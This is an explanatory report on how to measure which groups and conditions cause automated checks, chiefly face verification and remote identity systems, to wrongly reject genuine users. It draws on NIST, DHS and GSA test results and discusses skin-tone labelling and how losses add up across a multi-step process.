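# Measuring who is wrongly rejected or flagged by automated oversight

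## How one check can fail some people more than others

An oversight check is an automated step that passes a person, message or request, blocks it, or sends it for review. For example, a bank's app compares a selfie with a passport photo before it opens an account, a forum's filter holds back a message that looks abusive, and an AI assistant declines a question that looks dangerous. Every such check makes mistakes, and its operator often describes them with a single number, the average error rate. That number doesn't show whether everyone runs the same small risk or a few groups of people get most of the errors.

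The best-documented case is face verification, in which software compares two photos to decide whether they show the same person.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most checks work in two steps. Software first gives the input a numerical score for how strongly it resembles what the check looks for. The check then compares the score with a threshold, the value that separates a pass from a rejection. Someone whose score falls just short of the threshold gets the same refusal as an obvious impostor.

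In face verification, the software converts two photos into lists of numbers that encode the identity of each face, then compares the lists to produce a similarity score. A high score lets the person through. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) write that each vendor defines its own score, so a 0.7 from one product cannot be compared with a 0.7 from another.

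Checks on text often run in the opposite direction, so that a high score indicates a problem. OpenAI offers developers a moderation model that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, such as harassment or self-harm, together with a yes-or-no flag. The developer then decides whether to filter the content, send it to a human reviewer, or act against the account. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals, not as an automatic decision to block. It also warns that a safe reply, such as a refusal, can set off the flag because it discusses the harm.

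A check of either sort can go wrong in two ways. A false rejection is a legitimate person or harmless item that the check turns away or flags. A miss is an impostor or harmful item that the check lets through. For face verification the two error rates have standard names and exact definitions. With the threshold at T:

- False non-match rate, FNMR(T) = same-person pairs that score below T ÷ all same-person pairs
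- False match rate, FMR(T) = different-person pairs that score at T or above ÷ all different-person pairs

Raising the threshold T pushes the false match rate (FMR) towards 0 and the false non-match rate (FNMR) towards 1, so the system accepts fewer impostors but wrongly rejects more genuine users. The FMR is a share of impostor attempts and the FNMR is a share of genuine attempts, so neither depends on how many impostors turn up. The number of impostors does affect how much each rate matters in practice. Grother and colleagues point out that impostors almost never try to get through some access points, and that only the FNMR matters there.

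*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports that modern software has an FNMR below 1% with an FMR below 0.0001%, or one in a million, on photos like those governments use. Accuracy still varies with the subject's demographics and photo quality.

The older terms "false positive" and "false negative" cause a lot of confusion because what they mean for the person depends on how the system is used. In face recognition, a false positive is a wrong match. It lets an impostor in at a login, but flags an innocent traveller in a search against a list of wanted people. In a text classifier, a false positive is a harmless message that the software flags.

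| Check | False rejection | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Face verification at a login | False non-match ("false negative") | False match ("false positive") |
| Face search against a watch list | Hit on someone who is not on the list ("false positive") | No hit on someone who is ("false negative") |
| Text classifier | Flag on a harmless message ("false positive") | No flag on a harmful one ("false negative") |

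### The arithmetic of an average

Suppose 10,000 legitimate users go through a face check that wrongly rejects 1% of one group of 9,000 and 10% of the other 1,000. The larger group gets 90 wrong rejections and the smaller group 100, for an overall rate of 1.9%. The smaller group is a tenth of the users but receives more than half of the wrong rejections.

The 1.9% average is correct, but most users face about half that risk, and the rest face more than five times the average.

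Each group affects the average in proportion to its size, so a high error rate is harder to see in the average when the group is small. If the second group shrinks to 100 people, still with a 10% rate of wrong rejection, and the other 9,900 people have a 1% rate, the check makes 109 wrong rejections and the average falls to 1.09%. Anyone who watched only the average would conclude that the check had improved, even though members of the small group would still have a one in ten chance of being wrongly rejected.

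Some rules now limit such differences between groups, including NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which apply to services that confirm people's identities online. The guidelines require face verification to reach an FNMR of 1 in 100 or better and an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better, and to perform no more than 25% worse for any demographic group than for the population as a whole. The check in the example would break both FNMR limits, because its average is above 1% and at least one group's rate is above the roughly 2.4% that the second limit would allow.

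The second limit, of 25%, matters most when the overall rate looks fine. Suppose a check wrongly rejects 0.5% of one group of 9,000 users and 5.5% of another group of 1,000. That makes 45 and 55 wrong rejections, exactly 1% overall, which meets the first limit. The check fails only the 25% limit, which here would cap each group's rate at 1.25%. But that limit covers only demographic categories, and names sex, age and skin tone. It would not apply if the 1,000 were people of every age and skin tone who owned cheap phones, although NIST separately requires services to assess performance with the devices their users are likely to have.

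### By person and by condition

The cheap phones illustrate a distinction that matters for any audit, between errors that cluster by group and errors that cluster by condition. A group here is a set of people who share an attribute such as age, sex, skin tone, disability or language. A condition is a circumstance of use, such as lighting, phone model or the way the user captures the photo. Conditions affect whoever is in them, so the same person may fail in a dim hallway and pass at a window.

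The two kinds of error in face verification have partly different causes. *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's page of results by group, ties false non-matches strongly to image quality. Photos taken in too little light lose detail in dark-skinned faces, and photos taken in too much light lose it in fair-skinned ones. A camera not adjusted for very tall or very short people photographs them at an angle. Each of these problems produces a gap between groups, even if the matching software would have handled good photos of the same people equally well.

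In the 2019 study, black faces had the lowest false non-match rates of any group in US police mugshots. In photos from border crossings, the rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Grother and colleagues relate the difference to image quality, noting that police photographers used a standard set-up designed to give good pictures across races, while the border cameras fell short of the standards. The comparison is imperfect because the mugshot records listed race and the border records listed country of birth. The mugshot result may also partly reflect how much time had passed between a person's two photos. Still, a group that does best under one set of cameras can do badly under another, and a test using only one set would miss this.

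Singal (2026), in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, reports on tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency in which a poor automated quality score did not always predict a failed match. An operator therefore has to count actual failures rather than infer them from low scores.

False match rates differ between groups even when the photos are good. NIST's explanation is that the software generally gives pairs of different people higher similarity scores in some groups than in others. Operators nearly always apply one fixed threshold to everybody, so more pairs from those groups exceed it and are wrongly matched.

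A small shift in a group's scores can cause a large difference in how often its members are wrongly matched. Suppose the scores of different-person pairs follow a bell curve, and the threshold is four standard deviations (the usual measure of a curve's spread) above the middle. About 3 pairs in 100,000 cross it, which is close to the overall rate NIST uses to set the threshold for this test. If a group's curve is half a standard deviation higher, the threshold is only 3.5 standard deviations above that group's middle, and about 23 pairs in 100,000 cross it, roughly seven times as many. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, but the far end of most distributions behaves roughly this way.

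*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) also found disparities. On one set of real faces, the highest group's false match rate was 6 to 19 times the lowest group's at original quality, and 9 to 20 times after the researchers degraded the photos to security-camera quality. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that disparities persist in NIST's latest round of testing.

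The reason the scores shift is less certain. NIST says one possible cause is that developers train their algorithms on too few photos of faces from a group. Consistent with this, several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates on East Asian faces, while most others had high ones. But Grother and colleagues did not try to establish causes, and a developer's location is only a rough proxy for its training data.

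Who can fix an error depends on its cause. A user can often fix a bad photo. Anthropic asks some users of its AI assistant, Claude, for an ID and sometimes a selfie before they can use certain features. Its help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, says that retaking the photo in better lighting or using another ID resolves most failures. Better lighting won't correct a shifted score distribution. Only the developer can retrain the software, and only the operator can change the threshold or choose another product.

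### Face verification as a model for other checks

Face verification is useful to learn from mainly because the testers know the right answer. Grother and colleagues ran 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people through 189 algorithms from 99 developers. The photos came from US arrests, immigration and visa applications, and border crossings, and the records link each photo to a person. The testers therefore knew whether each pair of photos showed the same person before the software scored it. They didn't have to judge any pair themselves, so two teams with the same photos, software and threshold would get the same FNMR.

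Researchers have known about the broad effects of age and sex on face recognition since 2003, and in 2017 NIST began publishing face verification results by group about once a month. NIST now requires identity services to have independent bodies test their software, including by demographic group, and to publish the results. Few other automated checks on people have a comparable record of testing. Face checks have also become part of access to AI, through Anthropic's ID checks and ChatGPT's age checks.

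People often cite the wrong evidence about bias in face recognition. Grother and colleagues complain that much of the public debate rests on two studies of software that guesses a person's gender from one photo. Face recognition compares two photos, which is a different task that uses different methods, so an error rate for one doesn't apply to the other.

The comparison between face verification and AI safeguards is weakest when testers need to know the right answer. Two photos either show the same person or they don't, but there is no equally clear fact about whether a request is harmless. A worried parent and someone who means harm may ask in identical words which cleaning products are dangerous together. Testers therefore have to rely on labels from human or AI annotators, who disagree with one another.

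How much annotators disagree depends on the material. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) compares fresh human judgements of prompts with the existing labels in a widely used safety dataset. The annotators agreed with the old label on 72.5% of prompts, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful, and changed 12.3% from harmful to safe. Much of the disagreement came from prompts written to disguise their purpose. Annotators relabelled 18.7% of the supposedly safe ones as harmful, compared with 7.0% of ordinary prompts labelled safe. Even 7.0% is large compared with the average error rate of 1.9% in the 10,000-user example. If disputed labels are more common in one group's requests than in another's, the labels alone could produce an apparent gap between the groups.

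Developers of guard models, the classifiers that screen what users send to an AI system or what it answers, have noticed the same problem. *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes a substantial share of one such model's apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels, and concludes that its true rate of false flags is lower than the benchmark score suggests. That may be right, but a developer has good reason to look harder at the labels that make its product look bad. The relabelling figures show that some flags counted as errors were reasonable, and also that some counted as correct fell on prompts that other people would call safe.

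Better instructions would settle only part of the disagreement. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) used five AI models as annotators and found that any two gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of samples. The models were labeling an assistant's answers, not users' requests, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to checks on requests. The researchers also studied 350 conversations, each rated by 123 people. Some raters had misunderstood the task and judged the user's message instead of the reply. Others interpreted a vague policy differently, such as whether changing the subject is a safe response. Some differences were linked to age, education and ethnicity, with groups giving weight to different harms.

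That last source of disagreement creates a problem that face verification doesn't have. Dataset builders commonly settle disputes by majority vote, which Oesterling and colleagues show can erase the views of smaller groups. An auditor who then measures false rejections for each group is relying on labels that some of those groups had little part in choosing.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) says that the company's moderation model may be biased towards certain demographic attributes. It reports accuracy by category of harm but gives no error rates by group of users.

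An auditor can detect some errors without knowing whether a request should be flagged, by submitting it to a check in two languages or dialects. If both versions mean the same thing and the check passes one but flags the other, one of the two decisions is wrong.

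## Choosing the groups and conditions to compare

An audit can only find a gap between groups or conditions that somebody recorded. If a test records each person's age but not their phone model, the auditor can't tell that most failures came from one model. The auditor therefore has to choose the labels before the test begins, and the choice of labels for skin colour can change what the audit appears to find.

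### Three ways to label skin

An auditor can ask people their race, ask them to pick their skin tone from a chart, or measure it with an instrument.

Asking users their race takes little effort, and the answers can show whether, for example, black users get more wrong rejections than white users, which matters in its own right. Data on race can't explain such a gap, because people of different races may also differ in skin tone, facial structure and even the phones they own. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) add in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* that racial categories change over time and differ between regions, which makes it hard to apply results from one country to another.

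The Monk scale is a common skin-tone chart of ten colour swatches, from very light to very dark, that the sociologist Ellis Monk developed with Google. People can use it at home, which suits tests of remote checks, but their answers depend on more than their skin tone. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2024), 1,747 volunteers rated their own skin and also had it measured. On average, Black volunteers chose a swatch more than one step darker than white volunteers with equally light skin. Showing the chart on a white background instead of a grey one made the answers 0.7 of a step lighter. Self-ratings can separate light skin from dark but can't reliably distinguish neighbouring steps.

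Many photo collections lack self-ratings, so annotators rate the pictures, which adds more error. In a second experiment by the same team, 1,523 people rated photos of eight volunteers. Raters of every race who used the Monk scale placed white faces about two steps lighter than black faces with the same measured lightness. Annotators for *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), a photo dataset with Monk labels, followed a ten-page protocol but agreed on the exact step only 38.8% of the time, though they came within one step 88% of the time. Rating people in person works better. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) report substantial agreement between two raters in a clinic, while ratings from photos taken in white light were 0.7 of a step lighter than the in-person ratings.

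A colorimeter measures skin lightness without relying on human judgement. The operator holds it against the skin, and the device lights a small patch with its own lamp and returns a value from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Lightness estimated from ordinary photos is less reliable. In the 2021 study by Howard and colleagues, the apparent lightness of one person's face varied by an average of 38 or 39 points across photos from different cameras and dates, about three times the 13-point difference between the averages for black and white volunteers. Photos matched the colorimeter well only under strict control. With a single camera, constant lighting and a correction for a grey background, the correlation between the two rose from 0.45 to 0.92.

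Instruments have limits too. A colorimeter has to measure people in person, so it can't be used to relabel an old dataset. Different devices can also disagree. In *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026) measured the same 52 people with two devices. Two people had very dark skin by one device's readings, and nine did by the other's. Draft US rules for testing pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, require at least 12.5% of participants to have very dark skin, so whether this group would meet the requirement depends on which device is used.

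### Why the label changes the finding

A bad measure of skin tone can make race look like the cause of a gap. Howard and colleagues showed this in 2021 by simulating face-matching scores for 345 real volunteers. They made the scores depend on measured skin lightness, gender and age, but not on race. They then used a standard statistical procedure to select the attributes that best explained the scores in 1,000 resampled versions of the data. With colorimeter readings of lightness, the procedure selected lightness 97.2% of the time and race 16.5%. When lightness was instead taken from assorted photos, it selected race 99.6% of the time and lightness 29.2%. Race correlates with true skin lightness, so it supplied information that the noisy photo readings had lost.

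A simulation can't show how many published audits have made this mistake. But tests on real systems also suggest that measured lightness better predicts certain failures. For each of 148 combinations of camera and matching software tested for the US Department of Homeland Security, Sirotin and Vemury (2021) looked for the set of attributes that best explained people's same-person scores. Face lightness appeared in 61% of the resulting models and race in 6%.

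In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (2025), Cook, Cuffney and colleagues tested two camera kiosks for travellers on 624 volunteers. One kiosk failed to get a usable photo of 9.40% of black volunteers and 4.02% of white volunteers. When the researchers grouped the same people by measured skin lightness instead of race, the difference was much larger, with failure rates of 17.74% in the darkest band and zero in one of the lighter bands.

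Skin lightness is less useful for explaining false matches. Howard and colleagues cite an earlier study in which African American subjects had a higher false match rate that skin tone did not explain. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, correcting for image quality, gender, age and accessories reduced the effect of ancestry on scores for pairs of different people only from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations. An auditor who recorded only skin lightness could miss such differences between groups.

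It therefore makes sense to ask for race in every test and to measure skin lightness when people attend in person. Race shows which groups the errors affect, and measured lightness helps explain failures that begin at the camera. For a remote test, a self-rating on the Monk scale is a reasonable fallback, provided everyone sees the same chart on the same background. The older Fitzpatrick scale is a worse choice. It sorts people into six types by how their skin reacts to the sun, and in the 2021 study it predicted measured lightness less well than race did.

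### Overlapping groups

People belong to several groups at once, so separate results for women and for dark-skinned people can understate the errors that dark-skinned women face. The best-known example comes from Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study of software that guesses gender. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reports that one product in that study misclassified 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Those figures don't apply to face verification, but any check can have higher error rates for people in overlapping groups.

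Each added attribute multiplies the number of groups and leaves fewer people in each. Three bands of skin tone, two sexes and three age bands make 18 groups. A test with 634 volunteers, large by laboratory standards, would have about 35 people in each group if they were spread evenly, far too few to measure a rejection rate near 1%. The forensic study used 4,991 computer-generated people across 18 ancestries, two genders and five age bands, which makes 180 groups with an average of 28 people.

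Real samples are rarely spread evenly across groups. *Envisage* (2026), an evaluation of software that previews the results of cosmetic nose surgery, sorted 65 faces by skin tone on the ten-step Monk scale. Five steps had no faces, one had a single face, and two had 58 of the 65. Average face-recognition similarity was lower on one of the darker steps, but that step had only four people, so the paper rightly draws no firm conclusion.

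Even NIST, with millions of photos, breaks down false matches more finely than false non-matches. It summarizes false matches for 50 groups, one for each combination of five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. It summarizes false non-matches by region of birth alone, so that region's average would hide a problem confined to older women from one region.

Auditors often merge small groups. In the kiosk study, Cook and colleagues reduced seven racial categories to Black, White and Other, which hid any differences among Asian, Hispanic and Native American volunteers. Fitting one statistical model to everyone avoids some of this merging, because a continuous measure such as skin lightness doesn't have to be divided into bands. But the kiosk model had no terms for combinations of attributes. It used the same factor for women and men to describe how much darker skin raised the odds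 of failure, so it couldn't have detected an extra problem for dark-skinned women.

A better plan is to choose a few overlaps between groups before the test, based on earlier failures or complaints, and recruit enough people for each. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues did something similar for single groups, with a second round of recruitment for people with very light or very dark skin.

### Lighting, phones and capture

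Conditions are easier to study than groups in one respect, because the same person can go through all of them. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) used this in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, a DHS study of liveness checks, which test whether a selfie shows a person who is present and not a photo, screen or mask. All the checks were passive, meaning they judged an ordinary selfie without asking the user to blink or turn.

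The test took place in September 2024 with 634 paid volunteers. Each used three phones, an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22, in up to three settings:

- **Office light:** a staff member guided the volunteer and reviewed the picture, in lighting of 600–650 lux (the standard unit of illumination).
- **Low light:** staff gave the same help, but at 0–20 lux.
- **Automatic capture:** the volunteer followed instructions on the screen without help, in lighting of 600–650 lux, and an app decided when to take the picture.

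Everyone did the automatic capture, and about half did the other two. The researchers then ran the selfies through nine commercial systems from different vendors. Each vendor had set its system to reject 1% of genuine users. The researchers counted a system's failure to respond as a rejection. They judged each system by the percentage of genuine selfies it rejected on its worst phone, against a benchmark of 3%. The table gives these percentages.

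| System | Office light | Automatic capture | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| B | 44 | 24 | 31 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 66 |
| D | 0 | 21 | 7 |
| E | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| F | 5 | 39 | 50 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| H | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| I | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Systems below 3% | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The office-light results alone would have given a buyer no reason to prefer System G to System C. But in low light, System C rejected 66% of selfies from the iPhone, 38% from the Pixel and 4% from the Samsung. The worst phone for liveness checks varied by system, since System D did worst with the Samsung and System I with the Pixel. The problems came from particular pairings of phone and software, so an auditor can't extrapolate from tests on one phone.

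To estimate the effect of each setting on a typical system, the researchers fitted a mixed model, a regression that allows each vendor, and each phone within a vendor, its own baseline:

log-odds of rejection = overall baseline + vendor + phone within vendor + setting

Low light multiplied the odds of rejection (the chance of rejection divided by the chance of passing) by about four, and automatic capture multiplied them by about two. Under this model, a system that rejected 1.4% of genuine users in office light would reject 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light.

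These predictions are well below the plain averages of 4% in office light, 8% with automatic capture and 14% in low light, because the predictions are for a typical system, while a few very bad systems raise the averages. Differences between systems matter as much as the settings. The predicted office-light rate ranges from 0.3% to 6.3% for vendors within one standard deviation of the typical vendor, and from 0.5% to 3.9% for phones within one standard deviation of the typical phone.

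The low-light result is easier to interpret than the automatic-capture result because staff guidance stayed the same. With automatic capture, the volunteers had no human guide, the light was warmer and came from further in front, and the iPhone app cropped faces differently from the Android one. The doubling of the odds therefore can't be attributed to automation alone. The study measured only wrong rejections, so it can't show whether System G was equally good at stopping impostors, and none of its three phones was a budget model.

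Howard and colleagues also collected the data needed to compare groups. They recorded age, race and sex, measured each willing volunteer's skin with a colorimeter, and divided the readings into three bands. Their paper shows that low light causes many wrong rejections, but it gives no error rates by skin tone or any other personal attribute, so readers can't tell whether some groups were wrongly rejected more often than others. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) concentrated on demographic groups instead.

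An earlier DHS test did compare results by group. According to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*, 44 of 48 combinations of software and phone met a 1% error benchmark for every group when the selfies were controlled, and 41 did when they were not. With uncontrolled selfies, some combinations made more errors on men, people over 60 and those with the darkest skin. The test measured how well the software processed and matched selfies, not how well it detected liveness, so it can't supply the group results missing from the later study. DHS has since finished a newer round, which included 1,632 volunteers in its matching tests, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*.

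### When a condition looks like a group

System C's low-light results show how easily a difference between phones can be mistaken for a difference between demographic groups. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and everyone takes one selfie in a dim room. In group A, 800 people have the iPhone and 200 the Samsung, and in group B the numbers are reversed. If System C rejects 66% of iPhone selfies and 4% of Samsung selfies in both groups, it rejects about 54% of group A's selfies and 16% of group B's.

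| Phone | Group A: rejected / attempts | Group B: rejected / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 14 | 528 / 800 | 132 / 200 |
| Galaxy S22 | 8 / 200 | 32 / 800 |
| Total | 536 / 1,000 | 164 / 1,000 |

Group A's rejection rate is 53.6%, more than three times group B's 16.4%, even though group membership made no difference on either phone. The gap comes from the different mix of phones in each group. Lighting can create a similar gap if members of one group verify themselves at night more often. An uneven mix of phones can also hide a real gap if the software works less well for one group but that group owns more of the better phones.

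Comparing people on the same phone in the same light removes this kind of confusion. It doesn't always remove the gap, because a condition may be harmless to one group and harmful to another. Camera exposure is one example. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, tested 11 commercial systems for capturing face images on 363 people and scored all the pictures with one matching algorithm. People whose skin reflected less light took longer to get through and had lower same-person scores. The effect varied in size between systems and almost vanished for the most accurate one. Since the matching algorithm was the same throughout, the variation must have come from how the systems took their pictures.

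The kiosk study found an even sharper contrast. The researchers ran OpenCV's free, widely used face detector on two sets of photos of nearly the same people. It missed 0.32% of faces in posed portraits, taken against a grey background without hats or glasses, and 8.36% in photos from one of the kiosks. For the kiosk photos, the statistical model estimated a miss rate of 0.28% for the lightest skin and 24.34% for the darkest. The last figure is uncertain, with a standard error of eight percentage points, but the direction is clear. The gap can't be attributed to skin alone or to the camera alone, because the failures occurred with dark skin in a particular kind of picture.

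The age of the reference photo can also be a condition. Sirotin and Vemury found that men got higher same-person scores than women in 46% of their models when the reference photos came from earlier days. With good reference photos from the same day, the effect appeared less than half as often. They suggest that changes in appearance over time explain the difference, which would mean that an apparent gender gap is partly due to the age of the reference photo.

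### What the auditor has to record

To separate these causes, an auditor should record the phone model, the light level at the face, who or what took the picture, the camera's height and distance, any glasses or head covering, the age of the reference photo, and the software version and threshold for each attempt. For each person, the auditor should record age, sex, height and race, with a skin measurement from the same day. Failed attempts must stay in the data. In the forensic study, one system's default minimum face size excluded 22% of the images, mostly the hard ones, so an audit of the remaining images would have made the system look better than it was.

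If group A uses only iPhones and group B only Samsungs, no later analysis can separate the effect of the group from the effect of the phone. The liveness study avoided this problem by having every volunteer use every phone. Varying the order in which people use the phones helps keep improvement with practice from being mistaken for a difference between phones. Testing each group in both good and poor light shows whether poor light worsens results more for one group than another.

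An audit of a live service can't arrange its users this way, so it should report both the raw gap between the groups and the gap between people using the same phone in similar light. In the System C example, the first gap is 37 percentage points and the second is zero. An operator could truthfully say that the software treats both groups alike, but it would still have turned away 372 more people in group A. They may not be able to buy another phone or find a brighter room, and a blind user may not know that the room is dark.

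## Testing the whole process and not only the matching software

An audit that tests only the software that compares faces can miss most wrong rejections, even if it records each person's phone, lighting and skin tone. Someone opening a bank account from home has to get through several other steps, each of which can reject genuine applicants.

### How small losses add up

A typical remote identity check has five steps:

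1. The user photographs an identity document, often front and back, and software judges whether the document is genuine.
2. Software finds the portrait on the document and extracts it.
3. The user takes a selfie.
4. The selfie goes through a liveness check.
5. Matching software compares the selfie with the portrait.

If each of five steps passes 97% of genuine users, and failures at different steps are unrelated, about 86% of genuine users get through all five (0.97^5). The whole process therefore rejects about 14% of them, although each step rejects only 3% of those who reach it.

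Failures at different steps are often related. For example, a dim room can spoil both the document photo and the selfie. The total loss could therefore be as low as 3% if the same people would fail every step, or as high as 15% if nobody would fail more than one.

Gaps between groups also add up across steps. If one group passes each step 99% of the time and another 97%, a test of any single step finds a gap of two percentage points. Over five steps, if failures are unrelated, the first group loses 4.9% of its members and the second 14.1%, a gap of about nine points.

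Vemury (2022), writing on behalf of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in *Biometric and Identity Technology Testing and Standards Activities*, warns buyers that parts which work well separately may also work badly together. For example, one vendor's app might crop faces more tightly than another vendor's matching software is designed for.

DHS has estimated the total share of genuine users rejected across all the steps of many possible systems. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that across 3,024 combinations of document check, liveness check and face matcher, the median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users. Arun Vemury of DHS said in Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* that only 5% of the combinations accepted at least 90% of legitimate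 users.

Those figures probably make the market look worse than it is. DHS tested 12 document checks, 21 liveness checks and 12 matchers that could compare selfies with documents. Since 12 × 21 × 12 is exactly 3,024, DHS appears to have combined the results of separate tests rather than sent people through thousands of complete systems. Two of the 12 matchers failed on more than 90% of genuine pairs, so a sixth of the combinations would have been useless whatever the other parts did, and no sensible buyer would choose them. SAIC, which ran the tests, also sells testing services, so it has an interest in alarming numbers.

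### Stored photos and live users

Most published error rates for face recognition come from technology evaluations, the international biometric testing standard's term for tests that run software on a collection of samples, usually an existing one. NIST's tests on millions of government photos are an example. These evaluations are easy to repeat and use the same photos for every product, so they are good for comparing matchers. But they don't measure whether people manage to take a usable picture.

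A scenario evaluation has people use a complete system in a simulated application, so it covers the camera, the on-screen instructions and users' mistakes. Vemury's slides also describe operational tests, which measure a live service with its actual users. These are the most realistic, but the tester controls very little. Vemury notes that they can't answer questions about race or skin tone, presumably because services seldom record either.

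The DHS tests of document matching fall between a technology and a scenario evaluation, because volunteers took new selfies at a test facility in Maryland but the vendors' software processed the pictures offline. Mobile ID World describes the 2025 round as a test of performance "under real-world conditions", which overstates how realistic the test was, since the pictures were taken at one facility with three phone models.

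A system can make many more errors in ordinary use than in prepared recordings. *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms* (2026) tested software that keeps checking whether the person using a phone is its owner. The software wrongly locked out nobody in controlled recordings, but it did so in 27 of 121 recordings (22.3%) of natural phone use. A more lenient threshold cut that to 8.3%, but the software then took an average of 20 seconds to lock out a stranger instead of nine. The sample is small and the task differs from a one-off identity check, but the rise from zero to 22.3% occurred with the same software and threshold.

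### The GSA study

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the Login.gov shared login for government websites, conducted the largest public scenario test of remote identity checks. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*.

GSA recruited people across the US and its territories between August 2023 and April 2024 through community outreach, social media and survey panels, and 3,991 completed the full set of checks. They reported their age, gender and race, and rated their own skin tone on the Monk scale. Each person then photographed an identity card and took a selfie on their own phone, wherever they were, once for each of five commercial products in random order. The researchers removed most of the branding and gave the products animal names.

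They counted every false rejection, whichever step of the process caused it. They also reviewed every transaction by hand to keep fraudulent ones out of the results.

The researchers repeatedly resampled the participants to estimate how far group rates would differ from each product's average by chance. They used these estimates to set error bounds around the average, and called a product inequitable if any group's rate fell outside them.

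| Product | False rejections | Error bounds | Groups outside the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander (below) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black, and Monk steps 7–10 (both above) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None reported |

(The paper prints Hedgehog's upper bound as 63.1%, but its own average and margin add up to 61.3%.)

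Dingo rejected more than one in five black participants and more than one in five participants with the darkest skin. Many people belong to both groups, so these may be the same problem. Wombat's gap is different because one group did better than average and none did significantly worse.

Three other products, Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger, came close to having the same problem as Dingo. Their rates for people with the darkest skin were near their upper bounds, which were wide partly because that group had only 576 people. The table therefore doesn't show that darker-skinned users have trouble with Dingo alone.

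Hedgehog shows that a system can be called "equitable" and still work badly. It turned away more than half of all genuine users, but no group stood out from that average. An operator who checked only for gaps between groups would find no problem.

Participants used their own phones at home, so differences in phones or lighting between groups may explain part of Dingo's gap. But the same people used all five products, and Dingo's result for black participants was outside the bounds while Marmot's was not. Differences in phones could explain that contrast only if Dingo were more sensitive to them than Marmot.

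### Why matching alone looks so much better

DHS's 2024 demonstration produced far lower error rates than GSA's study. The DHS matching test used selfies from 1,633 volunteers, who each took one controlled and one uncontrolled picture on each of three recent phones. The testers set a target of one false match in 10,000. Biometric Update reported a median false non-match rate (FNMR) of about 0.2% for selfies compared with documents, and its article *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* adds that nine of the 16 systems stayed below 1%. Even the best product in GSA's study had a rejection rate about fifty times that median.

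The differences between groups were small too. The highest median FNMR for any group was 0.35% with controlled selfies (among black volunteers) and 0.19% with uncontrolled selfies (among people aged 31 to 45).

DHS repeated the matching test in its 2025 rally, with 16 systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that five met all of the department's goals and ten met a looser set of thresholds. Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* puts the goal for both failed extractions and false non-matches at 1% and the threshold at 5%, each judged on a system's worst combination of phone and issuing state. Two of the five vendors that met every goal, Paravision and Shufti, reported false non-match rates below 0.08% and 0.68% respectively. However, three systems failed to match more than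 half of genuine pairs.

These results look so different from GSA's mainly because an FNMR covers only the last step. DHS also tested the other steps, where the losses were much larger.

- **Document check:** in the 2025 rally, seven products wrongly rejected between 0.6% and more than 97% of genuine IDs, and four of the seven missed the department's threshold, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.
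- **Portrait extraction:** in the 2024 matching test, 55% of all errors came from extracting the face from the document. Only six of 16 systems kept this failure below 1%. In 2025, failed extractions differed between demographic groups for a couple of vendors.
- **Liveness:** in 2024, the median "active" check, which typically asks the user to do something on video, passed 85% of genuine users. These checks failed 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of older people. The median passive check made no errors, but the worst passed only 62%.

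Any one of these could produce a rejection rate like those in the GSA study. In 2024, DHS advised buyers to choose document checks with error rates below 10%, a figure that NIST's identity guidelines then adopted. A document check that rejects 10% of genuine IDs, followed by a matcher that rejects 1% of the remaining users, turns away 10.9% of genuine users before any liveness check, which is slightly worse than Marmot.

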